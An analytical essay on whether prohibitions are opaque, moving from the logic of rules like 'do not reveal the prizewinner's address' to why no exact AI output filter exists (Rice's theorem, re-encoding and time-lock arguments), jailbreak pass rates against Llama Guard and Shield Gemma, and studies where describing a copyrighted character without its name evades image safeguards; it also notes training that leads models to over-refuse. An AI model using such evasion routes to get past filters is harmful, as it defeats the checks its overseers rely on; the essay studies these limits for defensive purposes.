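Swapping "Ana" for "Anita" never changes whether the prohibition holds, because both names are rigid. They pick out the same woman in both situations, so their rows must match. The effect of swapping in a description depends on its scope. Let win(s) be the person who wins in situation s. With narrow scope, the clerk must not reveal the address of win(s) in any permitted situation s. With wide scope, the clerk must not reveal the address of win(a), who is Ana, in any permitted situation. The clerk would have broken the wide-scope rule in b, so an organiser who meant that rule would have to remove b from the permitted situations.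 She might well mean it if unwelcome visitors had been bothering Ana.

"Forbidden" is still less opaque than "believes". A rule against ringing extension 2 is also a rule against ringing the extension whose number is the smallest prime, since that description is rigid. But a caller can believe that he is ringing extension 2 without believing anything about primes. The Oedipus story is therefore a poor test of whether prohibitions are opaque. A ban on marrying his mother seems obviously to have been a ban on marrying Jocasta, but if Kripke was right that nobody could have had different parents, "his mother" is rigid, and "Jocasta" could safely replace it even if prohibitions are opaque.

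The clerk may also object that he works after the draw, when nothing can make Ben the winner. If we consider only situations in which Ana has won, "the prizewinner" always refers to her and the two scopes give the same result. Deontic logicians express this with conditional obligations, such as "if Ana has won, do not reveal Ana's address". Parent and Pichler (2025), in *Extensionality vs Intensionality*, accept inferring an unconditional obligation from a conditional one when the condition is settled, meaning that it holds whatever anyone now does. So the clerk can apply the rule to Ana by name once the result is final, but whoever wrote the rule before the draw couldn't have replaced "the prizewinner" with her name.

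### Goble and the case for transparency

The logician Lou Goble addressed this question in *Opacity and the Ought-to-Be* (1973) and in later papers, including *'Ought' and Extensionality* (1996). He argued that "ought", unlike "necessarily", should be transparent. The same would be true of "forbidden", since an act is forbidden when it ought not to occur.

Ordinary reasoning supports him. Parent and Pichler, who develop his proposal, give an example. If it ought to be that the Pope blesses the pregnant woman, and Jose is the Pope, then it ought to be that Jose blesses her. If her name is Marie, it also ought to be that the Pope blesses Marie. They quote the philosopher Héctor-Neri Castañeda's claim that "a man's obligations are his regardless of his characterizations". Pichler (2022), in *Extensionality of obligations in Åqvist's system F*, gives the example of a judge who says that "the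 accused" had an obligation to help. The judge means the person in the courtroom, and would still mean that person if the police had charged a different suspect.

The logician Paul McNamara suggested a counterexample. Suppose Jose became Pope by rigging the election, and Joey was the rightful winner. Then it ought to be that Joey is the Pope. Jose is the Pope, so by substitution it ought to be that Joey is Jose, which is absurd. Parent and Pichler reply that the argument uses "the Pope" in two senses. In one premise it refers directly to Jose, and in the other it describes an office that Joey ought to hold. The reply seems right, but it means their principle covers only descriptions that a speaker uses to point at somebody, and the raffle organisers may have been using "the prizewinner" to describe a role.

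Transparency also causes a technical problem. Goble discovered that, combined with some ordinary principles of logic, it makes everything true obligatory. Parent and Pichler give a version of the argument that takes any true sentence, such as "It is raining", and any person who exists in every permitted situation, such as Ana. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Ana is the person who is Ana and is such that it is raining. The description is contrived, but it fits her because it is raining.
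2. It ought to be that Ana exists, because she exists in every permitted situation.
3. By substitution, it ought to be that the person who is Ana and is such that it is raining exists.
4. Such a person exists only if it is raining, so it ought to be raining.

Here O means "it ought to be that", ιx means "the x such that", and φ is any truth. In symbols, the argument goes from t = ιx(x = t ∧ φ) and O∃y(y = t) to O∃y(y = ιx(x = t ∧ φ)), and from there to Oφ. If the argument were sound, a raffle clerk who printed the winner's address ought to have printed it, and nobody could ever break a rule.

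In Goble's solution, which Parent and Pichler extend to conditional obligations, a sentence holds in a permitted situation v if it is true of what happens in v when every name and description refers to whatever it picks out in the actual situation w. Step 3 then means only that Ana exists in each permitted situation. It need not be raining in those situations, so step 4 fails. This solution restricts the familiar principle that whatever follows logically from an obligatory state of affairs is also obligatory. The principle now applies only if the logical step would remain valid with every name and description replaced by a variable.

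The same method of evaluating a description from the actual situation makes sense of the remark that the Pope ought not to be Pope. If "the Pope" has narrow scope, the remark requires a permitted situation in which the Pope isn't Pope, which is impossible. Evaluated from the actual situation, "the Pope" refers to Jose, so the remark requires only that Jose has some other job in every permitted situation.

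For the raffle, this semantics makes "the prizewinner" refer to Ana in both a and b, much as "water" had the same value all along a row of the two-dimensional table. "Ana" can therefore safely replace "the prizewinner". But the organisers can still express the other ban in this logic by using a quantifier instead of the description: O∀x(Wx → ¬Rx), or "it ought to be that, for anyone who wins, the clerk does not reveal that person's address". The predicates for winning and revealing are evaluated in each permitted situation, so this rule protects Ben in b. Treating "forbidden" as transparent means the organisers have to write the two bans differently, but it doesn't settle which one they wanted.

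### Opaque verbs inside a rule

Even if "forbidden" is transparent, a verb that follows it may not be. Suppose a prizewinner lives at 12 Mill Lane. A newspaper that prints that address in a list of road repairs hasn't revealed the prizewinner's address to anyone. Revealing something involves what the audience comes to know, and people can know a thing under one description without knowing it under another.

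The philosopher Colin McGinn argues in *Is Referring Opaque?* that "mention" and "allude to" are opaque too. Someone who alludes to Clark Kent without knowing that he is Superman could reasonably object to a report that they had alluded to Superman. On McGinn's view, the word "mention" in the DALL·E 3 rewriting instructions makes it unclear whether an unwitting reference to a character counts. A ban on pictures that show a character avoids this difficulty, because a picture can show Mario whether or not anyone realises who he is.

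Drafters sometimes want a rule to be opaque, meaning that it holds under some descriptions of an act but not others, and they can make it so by adding "knowingly". "Do not knowingly reveal the prizewinner's address" applies only to a clerk who knows that the address is the prizewinner's. The rule then depends on how the clerk thinks of what he is doing, whether or not logicians treat "forbidden" itself as opaque.

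### Acts and what their agents know

Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher, pointed out in *Intention* (1957) that a man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that he is sawing an oak plank, or Smith's plank. He does one piece of sawing, which is intentional under the first description but not under the others. Donald Davidson gave a similar case in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). He flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counted this as one action with four descriptions, intentional under all but the last.

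On this view, "did" is transparent even though "intentionally" is opaque. If the man sawed a plank and the plank was Smith's, he sawed Smith's plank, whatever he thought. A rule against sawing Smith's planks forbids what he did, though his ignorance bears on whether to blame him. Oedipus makes this defence in Sophocles' *Oedipus at Colonus*, where he admits marrying his mother but pleads ignorance.

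Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), counted actions more finely. He treated flipping the switch and alerting the prowler as two acts, with the agent doing the second by doing the first, so he would reject talk of one act under several descriptions. But the disagreement makes little difference to someone bound by a rule against alerting prowlers. If flipping the switch would alert a prowler, he can't flip it and comply.

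Lawyers separate the forbidden act from the guilty mind in much the same way, and the US Supreme Court has had to decide what a defendant must know about a drug before a court can convict him. People who discuss AI models often merge the question of whether an output breaks a rule with the question of whether the model could have known that it did. If a model gives out Ana's address when nothing in its input or training shows that she won, the output breaks a rule about the prizewinner even though the model had no way to recognise the breach. Calling it a breach doesn't imply that the model intended it.

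The distinction also affects training. If a developer penalises every forbidden output, including those the model couldn't have identified as forbidden, the model's easiest way to avoid the penalty may be to over-block by refusing all requests for addresses. If the developer penalises only the outputs the model could have identified, the rest need another safeguard, perhaps a check by a component that knows the result of the draw.

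### Tests of opacity in language models

A model that applies rules must distinguish cases where one expression can replace another from cases where it can't. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether older models represent this distinction. They call a language strongly transparent if each expression has the same meaning in every context. If the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts, swapping co-referring expressions in such a language never changes the sentence's meaning. English isn't strongly transparent because it contains opaque verbs like "believes".

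Wu and colleagues first trained small models on an invented, strongly transparent language of logical formulas, each true or false. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to judge from a model's internal representations whether two new formulas had the same truth value. For a model built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the probe was right 98.8% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 79.9% when they altered the language so that certain negations changed the values of symbols elsewhere in the formula. The probe was much less accurate for a model built like RoBERTa, which learns by filling in missing words, and did no better than chance with the altered language.

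For English, the researchers tested GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and BERT-large (340 million) on thousands of sentence pairs in which one sentence used a name where the other used a description. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" counted as non-equivalent, since she might want to meet Gagarin without knowing that he has been to space. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" counted as equivalent. They kept only names and descriptions that the model could connect when prompted, so that missing factual knowledge wouldn't explain a failure.

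The probe scored 100% on these simple pairs, but it could have done so by detecting verbs such as "wants". Wu and colleagues therefore joined two clauses in each sentence, one with a verb of this sort and one without, so that the right answer depended on which clause contained the swap. Accuracy dropped to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large, where guessing would give 50%. The probe labelled most pairs "equivalent", and for GPT-2-XL it got only 15.5% of the non-equivalent pairs right. A second test, without a probe, measured the similarity between the model's representations of the two sentences. Similarity did not differ significantly between transparent and opaque verbs (p = 0.64 for GPT-2-XL and 0.45 for BERT-large).

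This is evidence that the distinction was hard to extract from those two models, but it doesn't show that they lacked it. The probe was simple and used only one summary of each sentence, so it would have missed information stored elsewhere. Wu and colleagues also found signs that further training on labelled examples could teach the distinction, and they thought that untrained people would often call the opaque pairs equivalent. None of the sentences tested the word "forbidden". GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the result is now a historical one.

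In 2023, Schouten and colleagues tested whether models could tell de re from de dicto readings, using 500 items about facts that had changed over time, such as which military unit a soldier belonged to or where a ship was registered. Each item included enough facts to rule out one reading. GPT-4 did best, scoring 83.2% when it reasoned step by step. It identified 99% of the de dicto cases but only 67% of the de re ones, and 20% of the de re ones without step-by-step reasoning. In a typical error, it rejected a statement about the birthplace of a town's current leader because she hadn't been in office at the date mentioned, although the de re reading didn't require that. A reader who made the same mistake with a ban on pictures of the mayor would allow a photograph taken before the election, even if whoever wrote the ban wanted to protect the person.

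More recent work has mostly concerned belief. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (2026) reports success on a standard test of reasoning about other minds, whereas PsyPost's *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* describes a study led by James Zou of Stanford University, which found that models struggle when a person's beliefs conflict with the facts. Tracking a false belief is related to opacity, but a model could do it well and still misjudge the scope of a description in a rule. Baryshnikov (2025), in *Semantics of Intensional Contexts and Generative AI*, remarks that authoritative sources on models and intensional contexts are hard to find. His experiment used one sentence, about a unicorn that Alice believes in and Bob talks about, and found that BERT represented the two mentions of "unicorn" as very similar (0.89 on a scale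 where 1 is the maximum). This is weak evidence about opacity, since two uses of the same word in one sentence would probably be similar anyway.

No one seems to have published a repeat of Wu and colleagues' test on models from 2025 or 2026, or a version for prohibitions. A version for prohibitions would be easy to build from the raffle. The tester would give a model the organisers' rule, say who won, and ask whether the clerk may print Ana's address. The tester would then change the winner and, separately, replace "Ana" with "Anita". A model that understood the rule as protecting whoever wins should change its answer when the winner changes, but not when only the name does.

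### Two readings of a safety rule

A rule against pictures of Mario, if read as a ban on the thing itself, covers him under every name and description, so nobody can escape it by inventing a new label. Most safety rules seem to need this reading, because the harm they guard against usually doesn't depend on wording. Nintendo's lawyers would object to the same picture whether the user had typed "Mario", "Gus" or "Luigi's twin brother". But under this reading a system can breach a rule without being able to recognise the breach, so a developer who adopts it has to supply the relevant facts or accept some failures.

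If a rule is read as banning a thing under a description, it applies to whatever fits that description at the time. This reading suits rules that protect a role, such as the winner of this year's raffle or a candidate in the next election, because the people writing the rule can't know who will fill the role. It is also right when the description is the reason for the ban. For example, a newspaper that must not publish photographs of jurors in a current trial may publish a photograph of a woman who served on the jury once the trial is over. A ban attached to her as a person would keep restricting the newspaper after the reason for it had gone.

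Rules about secrets are harder to fit to the first reading. Suppose Ana also writes an anonymous blog, and a model must not reveal that the blogger is Ana. Because the blogger and Ana are the same person, unrestricted substitution would turn this into a ban on revealing that Ana is Ana. This is Frege's puzzle about the morning star, applied to drafting a rule. The rule protects the connection between two ways of referring to her. The model may discuss the blogger's latest post with one user and Ana's raffle prize with another, and it breaks the rule only if it gives someone the means to connect the blogger to Ana. A list of her names and descriptions could not specify that, since each is harmless on its own.

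## Why no list of names and no general test is complete

A drafter who wants to ban something under every name and description could list all the expressions that pick it out, or write a test that sorts any expression. The list can require a great many entries, even when the target belongs to a small and tidy set, so it may be harder to complete than it looks, though each step only involves adding another expression.

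### Counting the descriptions of one character

Suppose a video game has 100 characters, one of whom is Mario, and a studio wants to block every description of him. It has noted 20 yes-or-no attributes that he has, such as wearing a cap or having a brother. Assume that each of the other 99 characters has any given attribute with probability one half, independently of the rest. If a user describes Mario by picking ten of the 20 attributes, the number of possible descriptions is

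C(20, 10) = 20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

Some of these also fit somebody else. The chance that a particular other character has all ten attributes is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so the chance that none of the 99 does is

(1 − 1/1,024)⁹⁹ ≈ 0.908

We should therefore expect about 90% of the ten-attribute descriptions, or roughly 167,700, to fit Mario alone. About 4% of the 15,504 five-attribute descriptions do too, which adds more than 600 entries to the list. The expected total across all lengths is about 856,000. If users have three common wordings for each attribute, there are about 10.9 billion ways to write a ten-attribute description, even with the attributes in a fixed order.

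Real attributes are not independent, which reduces the count. Characters with moustaches, for example, tend to share other features. But some attributes are so rare that one is enough to identify a character, as in "Luigi's twin brother". The count also leaves out requests like "videogame, plumber", which produce a picture of Mario even though they fit other characters too.

None of this rules out a test. The studio could store a table of which characters have which attributes, with 100 × 20 = 2,000 entries, and a short program could use it to look up who fits a given description and sort all 184,756 descriptions correctly. This works because the game has a fixed cast and the descriptions use a fixed vocabulary. Computer programs are the best place to start in finding out whether a test could be exact without such help, because mathematicians have settled the question for them.

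### Programs as names for functions

A program is a text that computes a function, which assigns an output to each input. (If the program never finishes on some input, the function has no value there.) The text is like a name and the function is like its referent, since two different texts can compute the same function, just as "Ana" and "Anita" can refer to the same woman. But a name refers through the people who use it, whereas a program's text and the rules of the programming language are enough to settle which function it computes. This difference helps here, because nobody can dispute what a program "refers" to.

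If a function has one program, it has infinitely many, a fact that logicians call the padding lemma. For example, adding a line that stores 0 in an unused variable to a program that doubles a number changes the program's text but not its function. A second useless line gives a third program, and this can continue forever. Therefore, no finite list of texts can cover every program that doubles numbers.

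A filter could delete useless lines before checking its list, but programs that do the same thing can still use different methods. One program might double a number by adding it to itself, while another counts upwards in twos. Even an endless list that a machine keeps extending would fail, because the Rice–Shapiro theorem implies that no machine can list every program for doubling without also listing some that compute something else.

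### Rice's theorem and its proof

Rice proved a broader result about tests in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Let S be a set of programs, such as those a rule forbids. Suppose S contains some programs but not all, and that whenever it contains a program, it also contains every other program that computes the same function. Then, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it is in S.

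The condition about programs with the same function matches the transparent reading of a prohibition, in which a rule about a thing applies however the thing is described. The condition excludes rules about a program's text, such as "the program must not contain the word Mario", which a simple search can check without error.

The proof depends on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If there were such an algorithm, someone could use it to write a program, D, that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop when given its own text. If it would stop, D runs forever; otherwise, D stops. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction.

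Now suppose that a checker C could decide membership of S.

1. Let N be a program that runs forever on every input. Assume that N is outside S. If it is inside, the same argument works for the set of programs outside S, because a checker for either set is also a checker for the other.
2. Choose any program q that is in S.
3. Take any program a and any input i. Write a new program T which, on input x, first runs a on i and ignores the result, and then runs q on x and returns whatever q returns.
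4. If a stops on i, then T computes the same function as q, so T is in S. If a never stops on i, then T never returns anything. It computes the same function as N, so it is outside S.
5. C's verdict on T therefore shows whether a stops on i. C would solve the halting problem, so C cannot exist.

For example, let S be the programs that output a picture of Mario, and let a be a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, stopping if it finds one. T runs a and outputs the picture if a stops. To classify T, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which is that no such number exists. For similar programs, it would have to settle every other conjecture that a search could refute.

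### Which rules have an exact test

Rice stated his theorem for the results that programs return, but a program can do something forbidden without ever returning a result. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a version for the sequence of actions that a program performs. They also work out what this means for filters on a language model's outputs, calling a filter exact if it stops every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce every finite string, an exact filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which strings are forbidden.

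When no algorithm gives an exact test, every filter makes infinitely many errors, because adding a table of corrections to a filter with only finitely many would produce an exact test. A developer who fixes errors one at a time will therefore never finish. Letting the filter read the user's prompt or using a language model as the filter would not help. A filter that makes random choices does no better, because on some output it is wrong at least half the time.

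The table applies these results to a drawing game in which users submit programs and one command, `place_mario`, puts the character on the screen.

| Rule | Exact test possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The program's text must not contain `place_mario` | Yes | Search the text |
| The program must not issue the command in its first 1,000 steps on a given input | Yes | Run it for 1,000 steps |
| The program must never issue the command on that input | No | Rice's theorem for actions |
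| The model must not output false statements about adding and multiplying whole numbers | No | Gödel's incompleteness theorem |
| The model must not output false statements about addition alone | Yes | An algorithm decides their truth |
| A running program must not issue the command, and a monitor can stop it | Yes | Check each action before it happens |

The table has no entry for a finished picture because Rice's theorem doesn't make it hard to tell whether a picture shows Mario. A picture of fixed size is a finite grid of dots rather than a program. It is hard to tell because people haven't settled how many of Mario's features a picture may contain, and Amer and colleagues assume that somebody has already set such limits.

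Their theorem about what a text might lead somebody to do covers messages to an imaginary reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. It would apply to a person only if that person followed some set of instructions in the same way, so they point out that it is not a theorem about persuasion.

### Filtering by meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already applied Rice's theorem to language models. They distinguish syntactic rules, which concern the string itself, from semantic rules, which concern what it means. Language models write programs, and a company may want to block some of those programs because of what they do. By Rice's theorem, no filter can sort all programs correctly by what they do. No filter can sort all outputs correctly either, because it is easy to tell which outputs are programs, and a filter that was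 correct for all outputs would also be correct for programs.

A later version, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), concludes that deciding whether to block text because of its meaning is undecidable. That is true of a rule that has to cover every program, but it doesn't follow for a rule about birthday poems, for example. Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited output length and memory.

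They therefore offer a second theorem, which holds even when every output has at most n tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces). It concers reversible re-encodings, which are ways of changing strings that anyone who knows the rule can undo. They assume that the model can apply any such re-encoding to its answer when a user asks, and that a re-encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can decode it. The filter sees only the output, and the user might know any re-encoding. Under these assumptions, the filter must either permit every output or permit none.

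A simplified version of the proof starts with a filter that permits one string, A, and forbids another, B. One of the reversible re-encodings swaps A and B and leaves every other string alone. The user might know this re-encoding and could then recover B from A, so the filter should have forbidden A too. The same argument applies to every permitted string, so no rule can permit some outputs and forbid others.

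Suppose a child calls Mario, Nintendo's plumber, "Gus." Someone who overhears only "draw Gus" can't rule out that it means Mario. A listener who had to block every sentence that might mean Mario to somebody would have to block every sentence.

### Testing the assumptions

As Glukhov and colleagues noted, the assumption about the model's abilities was doubtful in 2023 because models often made arithmetic mistakes. They expected models that could run code to come closer to meeting it. The leading models now routinely write and run programs, so a defence that depends on models making such mistakes has become weaker.

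I find the assumption about users harder to accept. To write a rule that exchanges A and B, a user has to know B, which is the text the filter was supposed to keep from her. A user who doesn't already know the answer needs a general re-encoding, which usually won't turn the answer into a particular innocent sentence. Glukhov and colleagues similarly concede that attackers typically don't know the set of permitted outputs and would have to use a re-encoding that doesn't depend on it. The theorem also treats an output as forbidden if it could carry forbidden content, however unlikely that is, so a filter that followed it would have to block even ordinary messages because they could be coded.

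If the filter also sees the request, it may be able to reverse a re-encoding that the user has just explained to the model. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the second theorem doesn't apply to filters that read both sides of the exchange. A similar limit could still apply if the model and the user shared a convention from outside the exchange, as the child and her friends do. Reading the request doesn't remove the obstacle from Rice's theorem, and it doesn't help when permitted outputs from separate conversations add up to a forbidden one.

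The second theorem already assumes a limit on text length. Adding one to the argument from Rice's theorem makes an exact filter possible in principle, because there are only finitely many texts of at most n characters and a table could record the right verdict for each. But the table would be too large to build. With 26 letters and a space, the number of texts exactly 1,000 characters long has 1,432 digits. Amer and colleagues add that if the rule is undecidable without a length limit, no single algorithm can produce the correct filter for every length.

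Limits on running time are more useful. If someone can calculate from a program's text the maximum number of steps it will take, a tester can run it to the end on a given input and see what it does. But she still has to choose the inputs, and a program that places Mario on the screen only on 1 April would pass a test on any other day.

Tolerating some error makes the largest difference. The probabilities of a model's possible outputs add up to one, so some finite set of outputs accounts for 99.9% of what it produces. Amer and colleagues consider a filter that passes only the permitted members of such a set. Nothing forbidden gets through, and the filter wrongly blocks fewer than one output in 1,000. This works for every rule, including undecidable ones. However, somebody has to sort the set correctly, and for an undecidable rule no single algorithm can do that for every set. The set might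 also be far too large for people to go through.

### Filters with less time than the model

Even when an exact filter exists, it may be too slow to use. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied what an external filter can do if it runs much faster than the model it protects. The filter can send the model test prompts during its own training, but it has no access to the model's internal workings when it is in use.

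Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to set but take a known amount of computation to solve, and cryptographers have proposed several constructions. The theorem also assumes that innocent prompts are varied and that the filter has to let nearly all of them through. Under these assumptions, for some models, a user can easily produce prompts that lead to harmful outputs, but no filter much faster than the model can distinguish those prompts from innocent ones.

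A companion theorem covers filters on outputs. The filter may run for longer than the model, as long as it remains efficient in the computer science sense. The theorem assumes that working out how harmful an output is can take much longer still, perhaps because the harm appears only when somebody acts on it. Ball and colleagues conclude that a model could produce harmful outputs that no such filter can distinguish from safe ones.

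The result extends to filters that rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it, as DALL·E 3's language model does. This extension also assumes there is a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in text, that survives every edit the filter is allowed to make.

The second theorem of Glukhov and colleagues depends on the filter lacking information that the user has, whereas in the result by Ball and colleagues the filter has all the information it needs but not enough time to use it. The theorem of Ball and colleagues therefore applies to some cases where a limit on length had seemed to make filtering possible. Amer and colleagues read it as evidence about how much computation filtering takes, since it shows that there may be no efficient filter even where an exact one exists.

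The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that any model in use is one of them. The 2025 paper acknowledges that the model in its proof behaves in a contrived way, but argues that flaws which once looked artificial have later caused real losses. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network by using what people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds that a filter imposed by an outside body should work for every model, so a single counterexample is enough.

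That reply is persuasive for a regulator or customer who has to accept the model as supplied, but less so for the company that trained it, which can examine the model's internals and use a larger filter. Ball and colleagues more or less agree. They conclude that good filtering needs access to the internals and about as much computing power as the model itself, and they recommend giving auditors access to the internals too. But a filter as powerful as the model raises the question of who checks the filter, as the 2025 version points out.

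The theorems are about the worst case, but in the conference version Ball and colleagues also tested two real filters. Of 1,097 prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, about 34% passed Llama Guard and 79% passed Shield Gemma. These failures are consistent with the theorems, but they don't establish that every fast filter must miss as much. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports an experiment in which harmful outputs became rarer as filters did more work but levelled off above zero. The experiment identified harmful outputs by keywords, so some of those that remained may have been harmless text containing the keywords.

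### What the impossibility results leave open

The theorems about undecidable rules exclude a test that gets every case right, but not one that makes only one kind of error. A filter can pass only the outputs it has established are permitted, so it errs only by blocking permitted outputs. Similarly, many programming languages allow a program to run only if its text passes a check that rules out certain errors, and the check also rejects some programs that would have run without trouble. A company can also require a proof that a program obeys a rule, since a machine can check a proof even when no machine can always find one.

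A cautious filter for an undecidable rule must block infinitely many permitted outputs, but this may restrict users less than it seems to. In the drawing game, suppose the studio accepts only programs inside a standard wrapper, which runs the program and halts it just before it issues `place_mario`. A filter can recognise the wrapper by reading the text. It rejects every unwrapped program, including infinitely many harmless ones. But each harmless program has a wrapped version that does exactly the same thing, so users can still do everything the rule permits, even though the filter blocks many of the programs that name it.

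The wrapper is a simple case of what Amer and colleagues call a monitor, which watches a program's actions and can stop each one before it happens. They show that a monitor can be exact when somebody has listed the forbidden actions and the monitor sees all of them. A list of names works here because the studio controls which commands exist. The list fails if a user can draw Mario from ordinary lines and circles, because each command is harmless on its own and somebody has to judge the finished picture.

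Over-blocking can do harm, so Amer and colleagues argue that a company can't call its filter safe merely because all its errors are refusals. They give the example of a security tool that excludes an unfamiliar approach somebody needed to recognise a weakness. They don't claim that any particular filter has done this, and their theorem only counts blocked outputs, whether or not they were valuable.

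An approved list is stricter still, allowing only outputs that somebody has checked in advance. Glukhov and colleagues suggest templates with blanks, all of which staff can read before the system goes into use. An email assistant, for example, might be limited to forms such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date]". The list blocks all 184,756 descriptions of Mario, but it also blocks most harmless sentences. The blanks need a separate check, because a blank for a subject line can contain anything. The method suits narrow jobs, including some that agents do with a fixed set of tools, much better than open conversation.

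For open conversation, the only option left is a test with a measured error rate. Amer and colleagues recommend that the rule state how much error is acceptable, for what kind of use and against what kind of attacker, and who reviews the mistakes. A tester who tries 3,000 randomly chosen requests and finds no failures can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about one in 1,000, but only for requests like the ones she sampled.

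People trying to defeat a filter don't choose their requests at random. Amer and colleagues express this as a lower limit on the expected loss per use, α × σ × λ, where α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is an attacker's chance of success and λ is the smallest loss a success causes. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time and causes at least $1 million of damage, the expected loss is at least $50 per use, however well the filter performs on everyone else's requests. For a filter that protects a cartoon character, λ is small and a low average error may be good enough. Where one success would do great damage, the tester also has to estimate σ, which she can't do from ordinary requests.

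## Filters and refusals that react to words

Developers release models without an exact test and combine simpler safeguards instead. Three common ones act on the request: a list of banned words, a rewriter that edits the request, and a refusal the model learned in training. All three can fail when a user leaves out a name, though for different reasons.

### How each safeguard handles a request

A word-list filter puts a request into a standard form, such as lower case, searches it for each banned entry and blocks the request if it finds one. If an image service's list includes "Mario", the filter blocks a request for "Mario mending a sink".

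A prompt rewriter, such as the one in DALL·E 3, changes the request instead of blocking it. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AMCR*, describe one in enough detail to follow. A language model first sorts the request into parts such as subject, scene, action and clothing. CLIP then turns each phrase into a vector, and a program compares it with a stored collection R of protected names, trademarks and characteristic features. The risk score of a phrase s is

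S(s) = max over r in R of cos(f(s), f(r))

where f gives the vector for a phrase, and cos is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Starting with the riskiest phrases, the language model proposes replacements. Whatever it removes goes into a negative prompt, which is a list of things for the image model to steer away from.

This rewriter can react to a red cap and blue overalls even if nobody has typed "Mario", because R contains features as well as names. But it scores each phrase separately, and people recognise Mario by the combination.

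Developers train a model to refuse by showing it many harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusting it until it treats similar requests the same way, without a separate list of forbidden words. The model builds an internal representation of the whole request before it begins to answer or refuse, so it can respond to a meaning expressed in unfamiliar words. However, it may also learn to refuse requests that share other features with the harmful examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) isolates these features by deleting the openly harmful words from training examples and keeping the rest. The harmless requests that the models refused had internal representations closer to those of the remaining wording than the harmless requests they accepted did.

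Only the word list works from wording alone. The other two also use associations that a model has learned, but none of the three examines the finished picture. The survey *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt rewriting with two methods that act more directly on the image model: removing a concept from its weights and guiding it during image generation.

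### The copyrighted-character study

He and colleagues, in a study first released in 2024 and revised in 2025, tested how an image model and its safeguards respond when a prompt leaves out a character's name. They chose 50 characters from 18 studios and their subsidiaries, including Batman, Pikachu and Elsa, and counted how many of them GPT-4V recognised in the pictures. They also measured whether each picture showed what the user wanted in general terms, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse, because a system that returned random pictures would avoid every character but be useless.

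Without safeguards, the main model tested, Playground v2.5, drew about 60% of the characters from their names. It drew about 48%, only about a fifth fewer, from 60-word descriptions that GPT-4 had written without the names. Five keywords did almost as well as a full description, and 20 did better. These keywords were chosen by how often they occurred alongside a character's name in LAION-2B, a huge collection of image captions. Captions were mostly a better source of keywords than text without pictures, probably because image models learn from captions.

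He and colleagues then tried safeguards on requests that consisted of a character's name. They used GPT-4 to imitate DALL·E's rewriter and combined this imitation with several negative prompts. The table gives the average number of characters detected, out of 50, over three runs.

| Negative prompt | Name sent unchanged | Request rewritten first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
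| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten associated keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Rewriting alone still left about 14 of the 50 characters recognisable, almost half as many as without it. This may be because the rewriter sometimes replaced a name with a description of the same character. Given "Mario", it asked for a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls, although its instructions called for a specific different character. Rewritten requests that failed contained an average of 0.67 of the top five caption keywords, against 0.39 for those that succeeded.

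The full combination also worked on other models. It reduced the count from 33 to 1.7 for Stable Diffusion XL and from 33.7 to 2 for DeepFloyd IF, but only from 28.3 to 11.3 for VideoFusion, which makes videos. Playground's pictures matched the general request slightly better than before, scoring 0.81 instead of 0.75. That score measures whether a user got a moustached plumber, so it wouldn't drop if the user wanted Mario and didn't get him.

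### How the name helps the system

In the table, the phrase "copyrighted character" made no difference as a negative prompt, while the character's own name cut the count with or without rewriting. The arithmetic of negative prompts helps to explain this. Most image models of this kind start from random noise and clean it up step by step. At each step the model makes one prediction for the wanted prompt, P₊, and another for the negative prompt, P₋. Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, give the combined prediction as

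E = ω E(z, P₊) + (1 − ω) E(z, P₋)

where z is the unfinished picture. With their setting of ω = 7.5, the model takes 7.5 times the first prediction and subtracts 6.5 times the second. The subtraction can remove Mario only if the second prediction looks like Mario. His name leads the model to a particular figure, because captions have tied the two together, whereas "copyrighted character" probably leads it nowhere in particular.

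Adding the character's name as a negative prompt also helped when users had only described the character, cutting the average count from 21 to 10.3. The system must first work out which character the user has described, and He and colleagues assumed for their main tests that some component could do this. They checked the assumption by asking a language model whether each of 200 descriptions of characters and 200 ordinary prompts resembled any copyrighted character. It flagged 93.7% of the descriptions and 3.3% of the ordinary prompts.

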